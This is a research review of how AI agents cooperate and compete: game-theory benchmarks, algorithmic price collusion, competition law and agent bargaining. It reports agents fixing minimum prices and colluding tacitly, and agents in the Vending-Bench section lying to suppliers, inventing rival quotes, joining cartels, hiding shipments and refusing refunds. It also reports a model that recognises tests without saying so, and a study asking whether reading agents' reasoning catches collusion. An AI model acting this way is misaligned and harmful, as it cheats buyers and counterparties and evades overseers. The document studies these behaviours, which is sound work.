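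### Do more capable models cooperate better?

Anthropic concludes that prosociality does not simply rise with other capabilities. On the shared server, its most capable models often locked the others out before making peace, because an agent that is better at carrying out plans can also use force sooner. Another experiment gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but most were never accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but only because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents worked on the same files and still got their changes accepted.

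Capability seems to matter more in these results than this conclusion suggests. Mythos 5 did best at making peace, pooling facts and spotting lies. When agents searched for software flaws, which they could do without relying on each other, a coordinated group of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws and a group of Opus 4.8 agents found 41. But all these models come from one developer, Anthropic, which may have changed its training as well as making the models more capable. It doesn't say whether it trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. Comparing models from several developers is a better test of whether capability matters.

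*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison with 15 models. It used 1,535 stories based on a catalogue of AI risks, each with the structure of one of six simple games. In one story, two defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Each model played against a copy of itself, once and without communication. The table shows how often the pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

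| Game | What makes it difficult | Best outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by defecting | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to back down, and a clash is worst for both | 77% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but on different options | 47% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperating pays only if the partner does too | 57% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 80% |
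| No conflict | Nothing | 100% |

Over all the stories, the rate was 61%. Pairs reached the best outcome of a prisoner's dilemma 47% of the time, well above the 25% expected from random choices. In the battle of the sexes, they matched slightly less often than the 50% expected from random choices. Being copies may have hurt them, because two copies that both insist on their own preference never match.

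Models vary widely around the average. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both cooperated 98% of the time, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, reached 77%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between capability and good outcomes.

The developer seems to matter more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were similarly good at competing and coordinating, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). From one generation to the next, cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose among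 Google's Flash models, from 8% to 57%. Both developers' models became more capable over this period, so capability can't explain both trends.

Some of this comparison is rough because the most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination, while the smaller ones also played against each other. But GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even when its partner had just cooperated, so uncooperative partners can't be the reason for its score.

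Affonso's results also show that models with similar scores can behave differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through nine rounds of a ten-round game and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. It cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and under 5% after its partner had defected, which is close to the reciprocity that an agent needs to protect itself. Its developer has not described any special training for these games.

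### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. In 2025, this seemed to make them less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a single round of a four-player public goods game. It cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 trials, while o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, cooperated in 16.

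Groups of four then played ten rounds. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, however, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions.

Whether reasoning reduces cooperation depends on what the model is trying to achieve. It might do so in a public goods game, since working through the sums shows that keeping the money pays more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, cooperated in 100 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas without extended reasoning and in 96 with it.

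Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar gap between reasoning models and other models. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round, and could join a group whose members rewarded or punished each other. Models without built-in reasoning contributed between 14 and 19 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5 and 13. However, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned harder, with 9.3 tokens at the low setting and 12.6 at the high one. Its earnings still fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens a round, below the 40 each copy would have had if nobody had contributed. The copies also punished each other more at the high setting, relative to the rewards they gave, and punishment takes tokens from both the punisher and the punished.

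Other comparisons don't fit a simple link between reasoning and selfishness. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) classes o1-mini and o3-mini as self-interested by default, but puts Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, among the models that pursue the common good even at a cost to themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in one-round dilemmas. The recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned. The only exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, so even models that don't reason may have picked up the same habits.

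The content of a model's reasoning probably matters more than the amount. When Cobben and colleagues examined the reasoning of four models, concern for total welfare was 21 percentage points more common in games that ended well than in games that ended badly, while talk of maximising one's own payoff was 27 points less common. More reasoning seems to make a model better at pursuing the goals it already has, and an agent whose only goal is to maximise its own points should defect in a one-round dilemma.

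### How far do these tests predict deployment?

Affonso tested some of the same models as Cobben and colleagues, and the two sets of results make it hard to call any model simply cooperative or selfish.

| Model | Both copies cooperate in prisoner's dilemma stories (Cobben and colleagues) | Cooperative moves in repeated games (Affonso) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | about 70% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 6% |
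| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 56% |

The two columns measure slightly different things, but that can't explain why OpenAI's and Google's models swap places. The settings differ a great deal. Cobben and colleagues used stories about weapons or elections with a single decision and no numbers, while Affonso used neutral labels and points over several rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, adding numerical payoffs to the stories cut the rate of best outcomes by about 11 percentage points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models defected in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. An agent that buys supplies for a factory will see both prices and emails from people, so neither version is obviously the right guide to its behaviour.

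Instructions may matter even more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated with its copy in 75% of the prisoner's dilemma stories, but it and other models defected almost every time when Tewolde and colleagues told them to maximise their own points. A firm that deploys an agent to negotiate prices or collect payments is likely to give it a similar instruction. Tests without such an instruction therefore probably make models look more cooperative than they would be in commercial use.

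The amount of history a model sees can also change how much it cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports tests in which models saw different numbers of past rounds. In one game, Llama 4 Scout, answering without explicit reasoning, cooperated 99% of the time when it saw three past rounds and never when it saw five. In the prisoner's dilemma, it almost always cooperated, regardless of how many rounds it saw. Agents at work will each have read months of different correspondence, and little is known about which of these two patterns they will follow.

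AI agents will also deal with other developers' models. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the rate of best outcomes fell by about 6 points, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. But different models are less likely to make the same mistake. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than the copies it tested, though still less than people would in the same situation.

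A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Cobben and colleagues had another model look for signs of this in the written reasoning of ten of the models they tested, and it found them in only 0.34% of cases. But that method catches only what a model writes down. Anthropic reports in its assessment of Mythos 5 that the model is often aware of being tested and does not always say so, which makes the model's near-perfect record of truces weaker evidence. The bias could also go the other way, since a bare table of payoffs looks like a textbook exercise in which the standard answer is to defect.

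The kinds of failure are more credible than the percentages. Anthropic based the shared-server experiment on behaviour it had already seen in real deployments. Anderson reports that during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 agents in separate runs coordinated with each other through real public code repositories, although nobody had set them up to do so.

An operator has to vary the conditions to learn how often such things will happen in a particular deployment. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) argues for systematically varying the risks and partners instead of inferring an agent's policy from one setting. A 98% truce rate among three copies of Mythos 5 is weak evidence of how Mythos 5 would treat a rival firm's agent if both were told to win.

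## What happens when AI agents set prices?

When the agents of rival shops cooperate with each other, customers pay higher prices. Competition relies on each seller being willing to undercut the others, which is a kind of defection, so agents that avoid price wars may keep prices high. Collusion can be tacit, meaning that sellers keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own.

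### How a high price can hold without an agreement

Suppose two shops sell the same product at whole-number prices, and each unit costs them 10. In every period, 100 buyers want one unit each and will pay up to 20. They all go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

If both shops charge 20, each sells 50 units and earns 500. If one of them cuts its price to 19, it sells 100 units and earns 900. Suppose the other then drops to 10 and stays there, so that neither shop ever makes a profit again. With δ as the weight on the next period, as before, a shop can expect:

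- from keeping its price at 20, 500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500/(1 − δ)
- from undercutting, 900 once and then nothing

The high price holds if 500/(1 − δ) is at least 900, which means δ must be at least 4/9, or about 0.44. The same reasoning explains how two strict retaliators can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

This is reciprocity without concern for third parties, here the buyers, who pay 2,000 per period instead of the 1,000 they would pay if competition drove the price down to cost. In this example the shops gain exactly what the buyers lose, because everybody still buys. Usually some buyers give up, and then buyers lose more than the shops gain. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates that in one standard simulated market with four sellers, 2% of buyers go without at the competitive price and 24% at the price a monopolist would choose.

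Undercutting is more tempting when there are more sellers. With n shops, each earns 1,000/n at the high price, but a shop that undercuts still earns 900. The high price can therefore last only if δ is at least 1 − 10/(9n), which is 0.63 for three shops, 0.72 for four and about 0.86 for eight.

Software that changes prices often can easily exceed even a δ of 0.86. A firm that values next year's profit 10% less than this year's, and reprices daily, has a δ of about 0.9997. So impatience is unlikely to stop eight pricing agents from colluding, provided that each agent pursues its firm's long-run profit. They are more likely to fail because they can't settle on the same high price without communicating, or because they don't notice when one of them cuts its price.

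*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the effect of poor monitoring. If a shop's rival notices a price cut with probability ρ, and otherwise carries on as before, then δ must be at least 400/(400 + 500ρ) with the numbers above. This is 0.44 if the rival always notices and 0.89 if it notices one cut in ten. A shop will notice if it loses all its customers overnight, but it might miss a rival's price cut if its sales go up and down anyway.

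### Learning algorithms and petrol stations

Calvano and three colleagues showed in 2020 that pricing software can reach tacit collusion by trial and error. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes that experiment and reuses its simulated market, as do most of the later studies. The market has two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1. Their products differ slightly, so a small price cut attracts some but not all of the rival's buyers. The competitive price, meaning the equilibrium if the sellers set prices only once, is 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.92.

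The sellers in Calvano's study used Q-learning. Given enough time, and without being programmed to do so, they held their prices above the competitive level and responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, then gradually returning to the high price.

There are good reasons to doubt that real shops would get the same result with Q-learning. It needs very long training. When Keppo and colleagues trained a pair of Q-learners in this market, they waited until the sellers' choices had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. Competitors can also easily exploit a seller that uses Q-learning. Economists dispute whether the high prices were collusion, since some later work suggests that the algorithms had not tried enough of the alternatives.

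Most learning algorithms don't behave like this either. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other algorithms in a market like the one with the two shops, where every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. After 10 million periods, prices had fallen close to cost in 25 of the 28 pairings.

The best-known evidence from a real market is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. According to Lee's summary, margins rose where both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, because it requires both stations to take part. If the software had only helped stations judge demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too.

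Other researchers have since found that firms that adopted AI pricing then raised their markups faster than other firms, according to Fish and colleagues. AI pricing may not be the cause, since early adopters probably differ from other firms in other ways. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, still describe the empirical evidence as sparse, and none of these field results is specifically about language models.

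### Small changes to a prompt

A language model can set prices in a market without first being trained in it. Several large airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI.

Fish and colleagues used two copies of GPT-4 as the sellers in Calvano's market, in runs of 300 periods. Each copy was given both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for itself to use in the next period. The two copies couldn't communicate, and neither was told that its rival was software. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

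The researchers tested two versions of the prompt, running each 21 times. One repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profitability. The other encouraged it to experiment and added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first prompt also knew that lower prices sell more, so the second prompt hadn't told agents anything new.

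A manager who isn't thinking about collusion could write either prompt. Someone comparing the two probably wouldn't guess that one leads to higher prices for buyers.

Part of the explanation is that the agents tried to avoid price wars. Agents with the first prompt wrote about avoiding them more often in their notes. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the next period again. This raised the agent's price by an average of about 5% of the monopoly markup. The effect of that one sentence was small, but it shows that the notes influenced prices.

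GPT-4 is obsolete, but Fish and colleagues later repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning and again found prices above the competitive level. Better reasoning may not help buyers, since it isn't hard to see that a price cut will start a price war.

### What happens when the agents can talk

Anthropic ran its own pricing game in 2026 with three to eight agents, which all bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10, so a price war "just burns everyone's margin". It also offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche, which would have divided up the market too.

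Communication doesn't change the incentive to undercut, so the thresholds in the shop example would still apply. But it removes the problem of finding a common price. Groups of three to eight sellers agreed on one in three rounds, while sellers in the experiments without communication often needed dozens or hundreds of rounds.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This is weaker evidence of collusion than the agreed minimums, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition. The further the matching price was above 10, the stronger the evidence, but Anthropic's account doesn't include that figure. The agents were probably also more alike than real competitors, which makes it easier to arrive at the same price. If collusion depends on that similarity,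 it might disappear once the sellers differ.

### Do differences between sellers protect buyers?

Keppo and colleagues tested this in Calvano's market with agents using a small open reasoning model from DeepSeek. They used the prompt to vary how much the agents cared about future profit, and they also varied how much of each other's past prices the agents could see. They then repeated the main tests with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

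| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek model | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with the same data | 22% | 57% |
| One patient, one caring only about the current period | 10% | 36% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | 7% | 42% |

Differences between the agents reduced collusion with both models, but far less with the more capable one. With GPT-5 mini, even the mismatched pairs charged more than the monopoly price. It's also doubtful that firms will often differ this much in patience. The impatient agent gave no weight to the future, and few firms that reprice daily would want that. Unequal data seems more realistic, because detailed information about competitors is expensive.

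The size of the rise also depended on which agents were paired. Pairing the DeepSeek model with a version less than half its size left the rise at 21%, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one learned to follow it. Pairing it with a Q-learner limited the rise to 2–8%, because the Q-learner didn't respond to the model's attempts to keep the price high.

Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding competitors breaks up collusion. They report price rises of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but they measure all of these against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers would lower the competitive price even without collusion, so each result should be compared with the competitive price for the same number of sellers.

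| Patient sellers | Average price reached | Competitive price for that number | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

On this measure, four sellers colluded about as much as two, and with three sellers the price reached the full monopoly level. Five sellers never settled on a stable price within 1,000 periods, so the claim is partly right, but their buyers still paid about 15% too much.

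Two studies from October 2026 looked at more varied markets. Lee used the cheapest current models from four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5 Nano and a DeepSeek model. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, with four sellers competing for 200 periods in each run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The table shows the share of the extra monopoly profit that the sellers captured, where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is a perfect cartel.

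| Sellers | Extra profit captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Mixing the models made little difference by itself. Mixed markets captured 31% on average and single-model markets 40%, a gap that could easily be chance. The most collusive market was a mixed one. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly held them steady, so a market with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a high price. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly less collusive than the single-model average, and after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, that result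 only just passed one of the two statistical tests.

The GPT sellers show why profit is a poor measure of harm to buyers. They earned less than competitive sellers would, only because their prices had drifted so high that many buyers left. The buyers who stayed paid more than a cartel would have charged.

GPT-5 Nano was also the least cooperative model in Affonso's repeated games, and Claude models were among the most cooperative. The comparison is loose because the tests used mostly different models. But the same tendencies could plausibly affect behaviour in both kinds of test. If so, training a model to cooperate in games might also train it to collude in markets.

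Bichler and colleagues found that the software around the model can matter as much as the model. In their market, every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, as in the example of the two shops. Language-model agents that saw both sellers' full price history and chose a new price every period kept prices well above cost. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing every 25 periods ended up pricing close to cost when they competed with each other. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects, though results varied a lot between runs.

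This fits Keppo's result on unequal data. Together, the studies suggest that what an agent can see of its rivals matters more than whether the rivals use a different model. This is bad for buyers online, where agents can easily see rivals' prices.

A firm might still choose the cheaper set-up with fewer updates. Against four older learning algorithms, these agents took 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting. So as long as many competitors use older software, the most profitable agents may be those that lower prices. That could change once most sellers use language models, because undercutting another quick learner is less profitable than keeping prices high alongside it.

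### Is it the threat of retaliation that keeps prices up?

In the two-shop example, the high price holds only because a price cut would start a price war. Fish's agents behaved roughly this way, responding to a rival's cut with lower prices for several periods. Lee's agents mostly didn't respond this way. After the first 30 periods, the Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five.

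Such agents are open to exploitation. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged about six cents less and made more money for the rest of the run. They could have undercut their rivals by much more. Lee calculates that if three sellers stay at the monopoly price, a fourth that cuts to 1.50 raises its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period and reduces each rival's to 0.08.

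Bichler and colleagues observed a learning algorithm that kept its price just below a language model's high price and took 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods, the model stopped charging the high price, and both sellers' prices fell. Collusion between current models may therefore be more vulnerable to an opportunistic rival than to one that is merely different. This is little comfort, because developers are trying to make their agents harder to exploit, and an agent that reliably retaliates is also better at sustaining collusion.

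Wu and Zeevi give a theoretical reason to expect less collusion. Earlier work had suggested that prices might stay high if sellers ignore their rivals' prices when they estimate demand. Each seller then wrongly attributes all changes in its sales to its own price, and the sellers' prices can rise together. Wu and Zeevi prove that this doesn't reliably keep prices high. If sellers experiment too little, prices may end up almost anywhere between the competitive and collusive levels, but if they keep experimenting enough, prices converge to the competitive level. A seller that tracks its rivals' prices also earns more than one that doesn't, so each seller has reason to start tracking them, and when all of them do, prices are competitive.

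This result differs from the finding that language models charge more when they can see each other's prices because the sellers use that information differently. Wu and Zeevi's sellers choose whatever price earns the most in the next period, apart from small random experiments, so they never hold back from a price cut for fear of the response. Language models do hold back, as their notes about price wars show. The proof is reassuring about simple statistical software, but we can infer little from it about agents that plan ahead.

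### Can a regulator read the agents' reasoning?

Unlike earlier pricing software, language models write out reasoning that an investigator could search for signs of collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested whether such a search would work, using nine models in markets with two sellers and eight of them in markets with three.

Three commercial models kept prices above the competitive level in markets with two sellers and with three. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured 98% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring, and with three it captured 36%. The figures were 56% and 27% for GPT-5, and 37% and 19% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the open models, which were older and mostly small, priced below the competitive level.

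The researchers then checked whether each agent responded to the factors cited in its written reasoning, and whether its prices matched the competitive or cooperative intentions it stated. Neither check identified the colluders. GPT-5 reasoned most accurately about what drove its prices but was still the second most collusive model. Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on the first check because it wrote that it was watching all its rivals, when their prices seemed to have little effect on its own. Its poor result may be partly an artefact, because no statistical test can detect what prices respond to when they barely move.

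On the second check, the Claude models were honest. They wrote that they intended to cooperate, and then did so. An investigator could have caught them by reading their reasoning, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion" is too strong. The evidence supports the narrower claim that reading the reasoning will catch some colluding agents and miss others. The study also had only six runs per model with three sellers, and the researchers identified intentions by searching for particular words.

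A word search would miss Lee's GPT sellers. They charged more than a cartel would have, yet only 0.1% of their notes contained words like "collude" and 0.5% contained words like "cooperate". The Claude and Gemini sellers used words like "collude" in over 20% of their notes.

Lee and Park recommend checking the agents' prices against the competitive price. This is easy in a simulation, where the researcher knows the competitive price, but a regulator has to estimate it from cost and demand data that firms would rather not reveal. They also suggest showing an agent hypothetical price cuts by its rivals to test directly whether it retaliates, though it might respond differently if it could tell it was being tested.

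### What competition law covers

The law in most countries targets agreements. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes the American approach as banning backroom deals and assuming that prices will then be fair. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law on the subject, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It doesn't prohibit high prices, or a seller's decision to keep them high because it expects rivals to match any cut.

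This gap exists because a law against tacit collusion would have to either forbid sellers from considering how their rivals will react, which any sensible seller does, or have courts decide what the right price is. The gap may not have mattered much with human sellers, because they often needed to talk to collude, and talking leaves evidence. The experiments suggest that AI agents need less communication to collude. If they do talk, as in Anthropic's game with the private channel, there would be a written record of an agreement, but no human would have agreed to anything, and a court would have to decide whether the firms had.

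American cases have so far concerned sellers that share a pricing tool. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the Justice Department's case against it centres on the use of competitors' confidential data. The law firm Morrison Foerster's November review, *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), reports that the department has reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord. The District of Columbia has also settled with more defendants in its own case. A federal court has let a group of state attorneys general continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords. Settlements can change how these companies use data, but they don't establish how the law applies to other companies.

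A clearer ruling came in July 2026, when a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a lawsuit about hotels in Atlantic City that a lower court had dismissed. The plaintiffs say that competing hotels gave current, confidential prices and occupancy figures to a shared pricing platform, knew that the others did the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. The court held that these allegations were enough for the case to proceed, but the plaintiffs still have to prove them. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, pointed out in September that criminal prosecutors face a higher standard of proof, because they must prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. He advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go.

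That advice wouldn't help with the agents in most of these experiments, which used only prices that any competitor could see. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, has the same limitation. It prohibits using a pricing algorithm shared by two or more firms, and fed with competitors' data, as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits pressuring another firm to adopt the prices such an algorithm recommends, and makes it easier to bring a case under California's competition law. But two shops that separately instruct their own agents to maximise profit, and never agree on anything, would probably not break it.

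Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has somewhat broader powers. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes four routes to collusion:

- firms agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did in a 2016 case
- firms exchange confidential information through a shared algorithm or data provider
- firms use algorithms that react so predictably that rivals can follow their prices and expect punishment for undercutting
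- advanced AI systems learn to coordinate by themselves

The first is plainly illegal, and the second can be. The third breaks the main prohibition only if it amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination between firms, and the same test presumably applies to the fourth. However, the CMA can investigate a whole market and may be able to fix problems caused by coordination without proving that the firms had any understanding. It can fine firms up to 10% of their annual turnover for illegal collusion, but a market investigation leads to remedies, not fines. A firm whose agent colludes tacitly therefore risks less than one that joins a cartel.

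It may also be hard to decide which firm to blame. In Lee's markets, the sellers that held the price up gained less from it than the sellers that followed with slightly lower prices. An authority investigating such a market would find that the firm leading prices upwards had gained relatively little, and that the firm that gained the most had never led.

The CMA advises firms to test how the wording of their prompts affects prices and to consider telling their agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that, with GPT-5 mini, such an instruction lowered the prices of two patient sellers from 57% above the competitive price to 29% below it. The instruction may not always work. Lee describes an earlier study, in which agents chose quantities instead of prices, where a ban in the prompt had no effect but outside enforcement did. A firm that benefits from high prices also has little reason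 to add the instruction, and an authority cannot easily check whether it has.

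## What can go wrong when agents bargain and trade for people?

When agents bargain for different people, the stronger agent may get the person it represents a better deal at the other side's expense. When many agents trade in the same market, their reactions to each other can disrupt prices for everyone. Some of the evidence on these harms comes from real markets, but much of it comes from simulations.

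### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the closest thing to a real test of agents bargaining for people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee got a $100 budget and an agent with instructions based on the interview. For a week the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

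Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Goods and money changed hands in only one version, where everyone had Opus. The comparison between strong and weak agents therefore comes from deals that agents made but people never carried out.

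In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. In the most striking case, the same person sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku.

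Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 for Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap probably overstates the Haiku buyers' disadvantage, because the two groups of deals involved different goods. In a like-for-like comparison, Haiku buyers lost less than half that amount.

The participants who got worse deals don't seem to have felt strongly that they had lost out. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Unfair deals in opposite directions could cancel out in these averages, so the participants' rankings of their results from all four markets are more informative. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. With so few people, this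 difference could easily be chance, but there may also be a modest real preference for Opus.

Asking an agent to bargain aggressively didn't significantly change how often it sold or what it paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher initial asking prices. A person with a weak agent therefore couldn't make up for it by telling the agent to be tough.

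### Why a loyal agent may exploit people

Suppose a seller would sell a bike for as little as $30 and a buyer would pay up to $70. Trading at any price in between benefits both, and their gains add up to $40. At $50 each gains $20, while at $65 the seller gains $35 and the buyer $5.

A seller's agent that gets $65 has done what the seller wanted. If it got that much because the buyer's agent bargained badly, it has exploited a weakness, but its task gives no weight to the buyer's interests. Aligning it more closely with the seller would only make it try harder, and a developer who tested it for obedience would find nothing wrong.

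The total gain is $40 at either price, so the lopsided split is a problem of fairness, not waste. It matters most if the people who can afford the best agents are already better off. The agents would create waste if they held out so long that they missed a deal that would have helped both sides.

Maximising the sum of payoffs also gives an agent no protection here. Under Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula with α = 0.5, a buyer's agent would rate every price from $30 to $70 equally, so a selfish seller's agent could push the price up to $70.

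Hard bargaining is different from deception. A hard bargainer asks for a lot, keeps its limit private and is willing to walk away, but the other side can still judge the offer on true facts and refuse it. Suppose the seller's agent describes the bike as sound when it has a cracked frame that makes it worth only $20 to the buyer. The buyer might then pay $50 and end up $30 worse off than with no deal. The seller gains $20, so together they lose $10. Deception can destroy value, and the victim can't avoid it by bargaining better.

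A deceptive agent also may not be serving its principal, because most firms don't want their software to commit fraud in their name, even if they never told it not to.

A false claim about a rival's offer falls in the middle. It changes where in the range the price ends up, but not what the goods are worth, and many people regard it as part of haggling. But it is a lie, because it works only if the other side believes something untrue.

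### Lying to suppliers and ignoring customers

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulation, an agent gets $500 and a vending machine to run for a year. It finds suppliers and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers can ask for refunds at any time. The agent is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. The suppliers and customers in both versions are simulated, so nobody loses real money.

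Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) draws a similar line to the one above, treating a request for a low price as normal but an invented price history as a lie. To exclude errors, the company calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Claude Opus 5.5 met this standard several times. In one run, it reduced the prices it had been paying by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these amounts "for months", though it had only dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda after asking for a $1.00 price and being refused, but it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched that price.

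The table shows average balances from the solo version, with conduct from both versions.

| Model | Balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes and proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
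| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

Customers also did badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 gave customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave them $655 and still won. At one point Opus 5 decided to leave refund emails unanswered because this saved money and tokens and it saw no clear penalty. The agents could report problems to a manager, but every report got the same automated reply and nobody intervened.

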